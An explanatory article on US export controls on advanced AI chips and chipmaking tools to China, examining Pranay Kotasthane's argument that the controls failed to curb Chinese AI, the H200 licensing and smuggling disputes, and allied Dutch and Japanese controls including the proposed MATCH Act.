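# Pranay Kotasthane on US chip export controls and the US–China technology contest

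## Kotasthane's work and the US controls it examines

Pranay Kotasthane is an Indian policy researcher who studies the politics of semiconductors. He is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, and chairs its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. Before that he worked on integrated circuits for mobile processors at two Fortune 500 companies, according to his Takshashila staff page, *Pranay Kotasthane*. He wrote the book *When the Chips Are Down* (2023) with Abhiram Manchi, and he co-writes *Anticipating the Unintended*, a newsletter on public policy. Since October 2022 he has followed the changing US attempt to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. His fullest treatment of it is an April issue brief, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026).

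The policy works through export controls, rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The argument centres on the GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that supplies most of the compute (processing power) for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of GPUs.

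### From design to finished chip

An advanced chip passes through several countries before anyone can use it. It starts with engineers at a firm such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factory, describing in code what the circuit has to do. Electronic design automation software turns that description into a physical layout, with tens of billions of transistors to the square inch. Three suppliers lead the market for this software: Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics. All three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though Siemens of Germany owns Mentor, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* points out. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the paper is its reading of the October 2022 rules.)

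The layout then goes to a factory, where machines coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern for one layer onto it, etch the pattern in and add new material. They repeat this for dozens of layers, while inspection tools check for faults. The industry labels each generation of this process with a "node" in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. TSMC in Taiwan leads manufacturing at the most advanced nodes, followed by Samsung of South Korea. SMIC is China's most advanced maker of processors.

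The factory's tools come from yet another set of countries. ASML of the Netherlands supplies the commercial machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. American and Japanese firms make much of the equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting. CSIS argues that the American share is so large that no advanced chip factory can do without it. After a sale, the supplier's engineers often have to stay on site to advise, troubleshoot and repair.

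The United States also has an advantage in software for finished chips. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, saves programmers a great deal of difficult work, which a customer who leaves Nvidia has to redo. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted several of these steps at once.

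Under the rules, an AI chip needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. A powerful chip with slow connections, such as one made for a games console, could still be sold without a licence. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, met both conditions. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban.

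The ban applied to every buyer in China, including American companies running data centres there. CSIS attributes this breadth to the failure of a narrower ban in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and the National University of Defense Technology kept using them to build supercomputers.

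The restrictions on chipmaking tools also had thresholds, set at 18 nanometres for DRAM (a computer's working memory), 128 layers for NAND (its storage memory) and roughly the 16-nanometre node for processors. SMIC had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel, and the rules cut that production line off from older American equipment as well. BIS also restricted the components a Chinese firm would need to build its own tools. China had anticipated the tool restrictions and had been buying far more equipment than its factories needed, which was an obvious weakness in the controls from the start.

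Under the rules, US citizens, permanent residents and companies also now needed a licence to help a Chinese plant make chips beyond the thresholds, even if no American product changed hands. Because the tools depend on visiting engineers, this threatened the operation of machines that China already owned.

To control chips made outside the US and China, BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule, which subjects an item made abroad to US control if its maker used certain American software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip is designed with such software and made with such equipment. A Chinese company could still design a high-end AI chip, but a Taiwanese factory that produced it would risk losing its own supply of American equipment. About 28 Chinese design and supercomputing organisations were already on US restricted lists, and those on the main one, the Entity List, could no longer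 have any chips made abroad.

When news of the chip ban broke in September, critics objected that it would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese rivals and so fund the rivals' progress. CSIS thought this reasoning was largely sound but that the remaining restrictions addressed it. Chinese rivals would gain the customers, but they would have no foreign factory to make their chips, no tools to equip a domestic one, and no components to build the tools. The CSIS paper called the combined policy "strangling with an intent to kill". One weakness of this argument is that it treats the American position as irreplaceable, when some of the tools come from other countries; the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023.

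### From the A100 to the H200

The 2022 threshold covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by failing to meet one. It slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS ended this workaround by dropping the test of connection speed. It kept a measure of raw processing power and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. Kotasthane describes this round as extending the controls to chips built on the same architectures as those already restricted.

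The measure is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions begins.

Although the H20 complied with the rules, the Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025. Kotasthane says the ban cost Nvidia a $5.5 billion writedown on unsold stock. The ban lasted about three months, as Becher also recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Washington lifted it in July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and during trade talks with Beijing.

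Chinese authorities then told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the H20, saying it might contain backdoors. From then on, sales needed the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. By August 2025, Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend production.

In January 2026 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, but only to buyers Washington had approved, and that the US government would collect a surcharge of 25 per cent. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure, more than six times the H20's score. Occhino (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* that each shipment must also pass a third-party review before export.

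By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Chinese regulators were letting in limited numbers case by case. The US had licensed each company for up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

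The licence figures are much larger. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the applications for chips from Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor. Sellers had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the approved chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. But the approvals run only from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*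 (2026). They indicate what Washington was willing to let companies sell, but are a poor measure of how much compute China has gained.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

All the rules so far governed where a chip went and who received it. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia, and receive the results over the internet. On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule that deals with such remote use, and it took effect three days later.

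The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The requirement depends on where the customer is based, wherever the data centre is; CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly places the data centres themselves in the embargoed countries. BIS will judge applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence, and one that was already serving them has 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get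 one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt there if they file reports. Chip factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not restricted when the designer ordering it is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which had sorted countries into tiers of access and which BIS never enforced.

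Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because supplying chips to those data centres involves no export, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### December 2026 and the dispute over Blackwell

As of the start of December 2026, an approved Chinese company may buy H200s if BIS grants the licence, the chips pass review, the surcharge is paid and Beijing allows them in. It is not allowed to buy chips from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation. There has been a dispute since the spring over whether Chinese companies have Blackwell chips anyway.

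US officials feared early on that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through their foreign subsidiaries, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance meant to close the gap. At the July hearing the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga complained that the guidance allowed Chinese companies to keep Blackwells they had already acquired through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that a company without a licence should report its own violation, which did not satisfy Huizenga.

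Reports in November, including Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), said researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in Chinese AI models. Such traces are evidence of which chips a developer used, but much weaker evidence of where the chips were located. Until 19 November, a Chinese developer could have rented Blackwells abroad without any smuggling.

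The best public evidence on chips physically inside China comes from trade statistics. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. By value, China records 75 times more server imports of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records exports by destination, while China records imports by origin, so servers that pass through a third country count as trade between the two only in China's figures. The gap is inflated because ordinary servers fall into the same customs category. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits little besides AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. This is strong evidence of large-scale diversion, but it does not establish whether Blackwell chips are involved, because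 a server's price does not identify the generation of chip inside. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also rests partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells and outsiders cannot check.

Nvidia no longer denies the smuggling. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He did not name a particular chip, and he maintained that the company had obeyed the rules. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation for passing chips to China and denies doing so. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz, which Nanos and colleagues cite, reported that Nvidia had asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The White House has so far treated the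 arrival of the most advanced chips in China as unconfirmed. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on 29 November that the controls would be "tightened up" if this proved true, according to *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

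## Whether denying chips to China denies it AI

In Kotasthane's account, denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them is supposed to deny it compute, and the lack of compute is supposed to deny it AI capability. The US policy works only if both steps hold. His first comments, in October 2022, were about the chips themselves.

Kotasthane told CNBC that China could make advanced chips without ASML's machines, "but the yield will be far lower, meaning higher costs and lower reliability" (Takshashila Institution, *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in the CNBC on U.S. export control measures*). He expected Chinese designers to fall back on "lower-end" domestic software, and said the industry would need far more capital and talent to "reinvent the wheel" at home.

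Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a factory spends $10,000 processing a wafer that holds 100 chips. If 80 of them work, each working chip costs $125. If only 40 work, each costs $250. Halving the yield doubles the cost per chip and halves the factory's output. A government subsidy can cover the extra cost, but it doesn't replace the lost chips.

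Yield falls without EUV because the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines cannot print the finest patterns in a single exposure. SMIC instead uses multi-patterning, which builds up a layer through several exposures that must all line up, and each additional exposure raises the chance of spoiling the chip.

The forecast has held up well. SMIC did reach 7 nanometres with DUV machines, and a 2023 teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone found an advanced Chinese-made processor. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, put the extra cost to Chinese firms at 40 to 50 per cent for 7- and 5-nanometre chips. The extra cost at 5 nanometres may be much higher. *From Chips to LLMs*, a June 2026 article by Kumar and Sahu, one of whom is Kotasthane's colleague at Takshashila, puts SMIC's 5-nanometre yield at about 20 per cent. At that yield, a chip costs four times what it would at 80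 per cent.

### The verdict of April 2026

In his April brief, Kotasthane credits the controls with achieving their immediate aim. SMIC was stuck at 7 nanometres while TSMC had moved to 3 and beyond, and he thinks the United States gained "perhaps two to three years" at the leading edge of chipmaking. He does not explain how he reached that figure, and it is hard to check because SMIC was already years behind when the controls began.

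Kotasthane considers the last link, from compute to AI capability, to be broken. His main evidence is that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models), became competitive with the leading American laboratories. He adds that Chinese contributions to open-weight models are among the largest in the world and that China has roughly half of the world's AI researchers. He also cites Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips. The company reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, its second-highest ever, and spent a record 192.3 billion yuan on research and development.

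The case depends mainly on the models, because the other facts are weaker evidence. Huawei also sells phones and telecoms equipment, so its revenue is a poor measure of progress in AI, though spending 22 per cent of it on research does suggest that the company can afford a long effort to replace American technology. The number of researchers is a reason China might withstand the controls, but it doesn't show that China has done so.

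To explain how Chinese developers coped, Kotasthane uses a framework from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. A country that is weak in one layer can make up for it in others. On this account, Chinese firms used abundant electricity to run larger numbers of less efficient chips. They improved their algorithms, for instance with "mixture-of-experts" models, which need less computation because they activate only part of the network for each query. They also had a large engineering workforce to get more performance out of the hardware.

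This is a plausible account of how a lab gets by with less, but one layer can only partly substitute for another. Huang says China has fully powered data centres standing empty. If he is right, China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips. Mixture-of-experts models also require chips to exchange data constantly at high speed. Kumar and Sahu report that chips running a large model can spend up to half their time on communication, and that Chinese clusters have much narrower connections than Nvidia's. Adding more domestic chips therefore brings a less than proportional gain.

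### Chips and models since April

SMIC has improved its process without leaving the 7-nanometre class. SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that N+3's finest wires were closer together than those on Intel's advanced 18A process, but its transistor density was 38 per cent lower. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also found a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals. An AI data centre with less efficient chips uses more electricity for the same work.

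Huawei is meanwhile trying to improve performance by changing how its chips are laid out. Its next Kirin processor will use a design Huawei calls LogicFolding, which shortens the distance signals travel, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. The claim is Huawei's own and concerns a phone chip, so it is weak evidence about AI hardware.

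China is making slow progress on lithography. By July it had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind of DUV tool (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). It produces about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China also had an EUV prototype, which had not made any chips as of August.

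In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said had 90 per cent local content. The source produced 15 watts, far below what commercial chipmaking needs, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put mass production three to five years away. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reached much the same judgement that month. Kotasthane's statement that SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometres was still broadly right at the end of the year.

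The gap between models is far smaller than the gap between chips. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, down from more than 30 percentage points in May 2023. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan put the Chinese lag at "several months or more". The two estimates are compatible, because a few points on a benchmark can take months to make up. On 16 July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and attributed a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency to its architecture, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones at the end of 2026.

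Nearly all of that narrowing happened while the controls were in force, which counts against the expectation that they would open a wide lead. But we can't tell from this where Chinese models would be without the controls, and they might have drawn level or gone ahead.

### How much compute China was actually denied

Kotasthane's most prominent example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model sent American AI shares tumbling in early 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia H800s. These chips complied with the October 2022 rules, and DeepSeek stockpiled them before BIS tightened the rules. R1 is therefore good evidence that clever engineering can stretch a limited supply of chips and that the first rules were too loose, but it is weak evidence of what a developer could do without any American chips.

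DeepSeek's V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the company previewed in 2026, is a better test. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before the launch so that V4 could run on Huawei's Ascend 950, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to it on the day of release. V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive coding, though DeepSeek acknowledged that it trailed the leading closed models on general knowledge. Kumar and Sahu call this a transition to "a fully domestic Chinese stack", but their evidence for that concerns only inference (running a finished model for users). For training, they cite several sources suggesting that DeepSeek used a mixture of Nvidia H800s and Huawei chips.

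Other Chinese developers may have had better hardware than the rules were meant to allow. In March US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language reporting, includes a report that big Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300, a Blackwell chip. Until November, Chinese companies could also lawfully rent such chips abroad.

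Chinese AI has not fallen far behind, perhaps because compute matters less than Washington assumed, or perhaps because China had more of it than Washington meant to allow. Kotasthane's verdict relies on the first explanation, while the smuggling and rental evidence supports the second. Better enforcement is the obvious remedy if the controls leaked, but a waste of effort if compute is not decisive.

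David Feith, in a statement published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for enforcing the controls. He calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" and complains that US policy has drifted. He puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. He also notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. Their statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls failed to restrict AI, although executives do have reasons to complain about shortages. Chan also finds that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of compute, though he blames limited capital as well as the controls.

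Some of the disagreement is about what "AI capability" means. A lab can train one excellent model with a fairly modest stock of chips, but serving that model to a whole economy takes far more, and China's shortage of chips for this purpose is severe. Kumar and Sahu argue that a limited supply of chips, the difficulty of assembling them into clusters and slow connections all hold back the spread of DeepSeek's models inside China. For comparison, they report that Meta had more than 1.3 million GPUs at the end of 2025, and that a single site of Elon Musk's xAI has about 555,000 Blackwell GPUs. If AI capability means the ability to serve models across an economy, denying China chips still denies it AI to a considerable extent.

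Kotasthane is more cautious in the body of his text than in its summary. In the summary he writes that the controls "failed to restrict AI capability" and that the causal chain is "broken". In the body he writes that Washington achieved its aim of constraining Chinese AI "only partially", and that at least some Chinese firms are quite likely short of compute. He also refers in the summary to "diminishing returns", which is a different claim from failure, since a policy can have diminishing returns and still be worth keeping. The cautious version fits the evidence much better, because the controls have made Chinese AI more expensive and harder to deploy but have not kept Chinese developers away from the frontier.

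### Huang, Amodei and the nuclear comparison

Whether a partial effect is worth having depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The Boeing remark is a jab at the argument that America wins if China builds on American technology, since it hardly matters whose technology AI runs on if AI is dangerous enough.

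Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said that Nvidia sells commercial chips, according to IndraStra's *Nvidia CEO Defends Chip Sales to China Amid US Export Tensions* (2026). He argues that customers who leave a computing platform are harder to win back than buyers of cars or smartphones, so the United States should not concede the Chinese market. In Kotasthane's summary, Huang thinks that American policy sacrifices the chip layer to protect the model layer, and that China has enough compute, energy and talent to build competitive models anyway. Both men have a commercial stake in the answer, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

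Like Huang, Kotasthane objects to treating AI like a nuclear weapon. He thinks supporters of the controls did this when they used Mythos to argue for keeping chips from China, as if the only sensible strategy were to get there first and then shut others out. Mythos is an Anthropic model so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company delayed its public release while American firms patched their systems. Kotasthane doesn't think a model like this changes the balance of national power, because other companies will soon catch up, and he cites a launch by the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 as a sign of this. He would rather countries like India treated AI as a general-purpose technology.

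He also objects to the assumption that China would use such a model to attack and the United States to defend, since both have offensive cyber capabilities and have used them. He finds that neither country credibly governs how AI is deployed. If a model can find thousands of unpatched flaws in major software, every country running that software is exposed, regardless of who trained the model. Kotasthane sees this as a lesson "about defensive readiness, not about chip exports".

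The last point is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that a lead doesn't matter because rivals catch up. Anthropic's delay was useful because nobody else released a comparable model in the meantime. If chip controls lengthen such a lead by even a few months, they give defenders more time to patch. This benefit is temporary, and it reaches other countries only if the patches do, but it is the kind of readiness Kotasthane asks for.

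Calling AI a general-purpose technology also doesn't settle whether to restrict it. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and that the country also plans to use it in factories, hospitals and schools. This range of uses is a good reason to think that denying China chips would do harm, because restrictions aimed at the army would also keep chips from hospitals. But we can infer much less from it about the size of the military risk.

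### Two feedback loops

Selling chips to China could still be worse than denying them, even if denial achieves only part of its aim. Kotasthane compares the two policies using a causal diagram. A plus sign means that two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls when the other rises. The diagram starts with US chip exports to China. When they rise, Chinese developers do more of their work on American technology.

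One loop, which Kotasthane calls the "ecosystem flywheel", follows Huang's reasoning. More Chinese development on American technology brings US chip firms more revenue, which pays for research and supports further exports.

The other loop starts when the United States cuts exports. China then develops less on American technology and tries harder to replace it. Those efforts lead China to produce more AI on its own hardware, and this success encourages more substitution. Kotasthane calls this the "indigenous acceleration loop" and thinks it sustains itself once it has begun. It also damages the flywheel, because Chinese AI on Chinese hardware takes revenue from American firms. He and Manchi argued in *When the Chips Are Down* that governments undervalue the option of making a rival depend on what they sell. In the brief, he says the United States gave up that option and set off a cycle it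 "cannot easily reverse".

There is decent evidence that China is replacing foreign AI chips with its own. Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 per cent to under 60 per cent. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) describes a related mechanism in which scarcity makes Chinese firms more dependent on resources, which gives them a reason to align with the government's priorities. But Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so some of the shift to domestic chips would have happened without them.

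The diagram also leaves out anything that would slow the substitution loop. Low yields and a handful of new lithography machines a year limit how fast Chinese chip output can grow, whatever the demand. At a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing, a speaker said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 for two years, and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. If that is right, China could go on substituting for a long time without catching up.

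Evidence of damage to the flywheel is harder to find. According to Roko's Basilisk, Nvidia was booking no data-centre revenue from China by the summer of 2026, yet the American industry does not appear short of money, judging by Feith's production figures. The logic is also flawed. Kotasthane describes exports as set by American policy from outside the system, but he also has chip revenue feeding back into exports. Revenue can do that only by changing the policy, for example through lobbying, or by paying for better chips, so that buyers want more of whatever the policy allows. The diagram includes neither route.

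The hardest question for the argument is whether renewed sales would now stop China's substitution effort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year's success raises the next year's effort by 30 per cent. If sales of Nvidia chips reduce that growth by 10 percentage points, the effort still grows by 20 per cent a year. It shrinks only if sales reduce growth by more than 30 points. Kotasthane gives no magnitudes, so we cannot tell from his diagram which case applies.

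Beijing's behaviour suggests that selling chips to China would have little effect. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China because the central government had "not let them buy the chips". Kotasthane's diagram does not account for Beijing blocking purchases, although he describes the Chinese restrictions earlier in the brief. The reports of Chinese firms buying B300s suggest that the firms still want Nvidia's products. But an American licence can make them dependent on Nvidia again only if Beijing lets them buy the chips, and so far it has let in few.

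## Why the controls depend on the Netherlands, Japan and other partners

Washington can decide on its own whether Nvidia may sell a chip to Alibaba. It has less say over chipmaking machines, because some of the ones China most needs come from Dutch and Japanese companies. If Washington bans an American company from selling a tool that a foreign rival also makes, the Chinese factory can order from the rival, and the American company loses the sale.

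### Tools from outside the United States

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and the leading supplier of immersion DUV machines. In Japan, Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron makes much of the other equipment in a chip factory. Japanese companies are also strong in materials. In *Siliconpolitik*, Kotasthane (2021) put their share of the world's etching gas at nearly 70 per cent and found that two of them made 57 per cent of the world's silicon wafers.

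The October 2022 rules covered 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. In principle, withholding one indispensable tool is enough to stop a new production line. But the advantage shrinks over time if Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell freely in China, because they have a large market for any substitute they develop. According to CSIS, Washington nevertheless moved before its allies because Chinese companies were already stockpiling equipment and because the United States wanted to show that it would bear the costs it was asking others to bear.

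*The Post-October 7 World*, a CSIS collection by Allen, Yeon and colleagues, covers the allies' side in essays by experts from the countries concerned. According to its foreword, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2023), the policy would probably backfire if other countries filled the gaps, with American companies losing much of their Chinese revenue "in return for only a fleeting national security benefit".

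### What the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted

The Netherlands had been blocking EUV sales to China since 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration. In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on tools for processors at 14 nanometres and below, according to Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*. The Dutch and Japanese governments then each wrote their own rules.

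Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 items, including equipment for lithography, etching, cleaning and deposition (Zhang, 2023). They were a sacrifice for Japan, because China had bought nearly 40 per cent of its exports of chipmaking equipment in 2021. Tokyo also worried about retaliation, such as a Chinese ban on Japanese electric cars, according to Organiser's *Japan, Netherlands, US place strict export curbs on Chinese semiconductor chip making* (2023).

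The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. In *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), the Warsaw research centre OSW expected them to limit the development of China's chip industry significantly. The rules left out some older immersion DUV machines, which the United States brought under its own rules that October. In 2024 the Netherlands introduced nearly identical controls on two of these, the 1970i and 1980i, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*. A later extension covered measuring and inspection equipment. Its purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, was to have ASML apply for its licences in the Netherlands rather than the United States. The later Dutch controls are therefore weaker evidence of agreement with Washington than they look,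 because they were partly meant to keep the decisions in The Hague.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China as the target of its export controls. Both governments applied their measures to all countries, whereas the American rules single China out, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank. This gave the two governments some diplomatic cover, though Chinese officials must have had little doubt that China was the target.

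In June 2023, the Japanese state-backed fund JIC was buying JSR, a leading maker of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. Kotasthane told CNBC that Japan wanted "to double down on its comparative advantage in materials" and that the purchase would make China uncomfortable, especially as Japan had "gone along with its own version of export controls" (Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in CNBC on Acquisition of Semicondcutor Firm JSR*). On this reading, Japan was going along with the controls while also strengthening its hold on materials that other countries need. Kazuto Suzuki's chapter in the CSIS collection calls this Japan's "strategic indispensability".

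### Why the allies acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Washington could also have brought the allies in through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods to control. In August 2022 it had put into effect a Wassenaar agreement to control software for designing the most advanced chips. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so after the invasion of Ukraine it was a poor place to negotiate anything aimed at China. The three governments instead struck their own deal, which was faster and involved only the countries whose companies made the tools. It also left out India, which has been a Wassenaar member since 2017 and would have had a say there.

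When countries impose export controls outside Wassenaar, their rules do not match. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, distinguish controls on listed goods, particular customers, particular uses, and services such as repair. The United States uses all four. If an ally controls only listed goods, its companies may still be free to repair machines they can no longer sell. In its summary of the study, CSIS concludes that American strategy now depends on whether allies can impose controls outside the traditional system, which it considers too slow and inflexible.

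### The MATCH Act

In 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill to pressure allies into matching US export controls. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) targets immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China. It gives allies 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. If allies missed the deadline, foreign companies would risk losing access to American technology.

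The MATCH Act goes much further than a ban on the best machines. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on immersion DUV machines, so ending servicing would gradually reduce what China can produce with equipment it already owns. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* sets out the case against it. ASML earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and roughly 16 per cent in the United States. China's two big memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML, and a cut-off would hit them during a worldwide memory shortage in which prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Beijing could also retaliate against the Netherlands. And BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals, so it is badly placed to work out a new one.

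The Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled items outside Wassenaar in 2023, so CSIS overstates part of its case when it writes that they cannot. Its claim that new controls would need slow and difficult work in both legislatures is stronger. CSIS also estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of China's needs. It uses this figure to argue that the West should keep selling to keep its leverage, but supporters of the bill could equally cite it to show that a cut-off would hurt China.

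The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, calling its reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). At the start of December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). The Dutch have been restricting ASML for seven years, so the dispute is mainly about how far the limits should go and who sets them.

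### Kotasthane's two-part test

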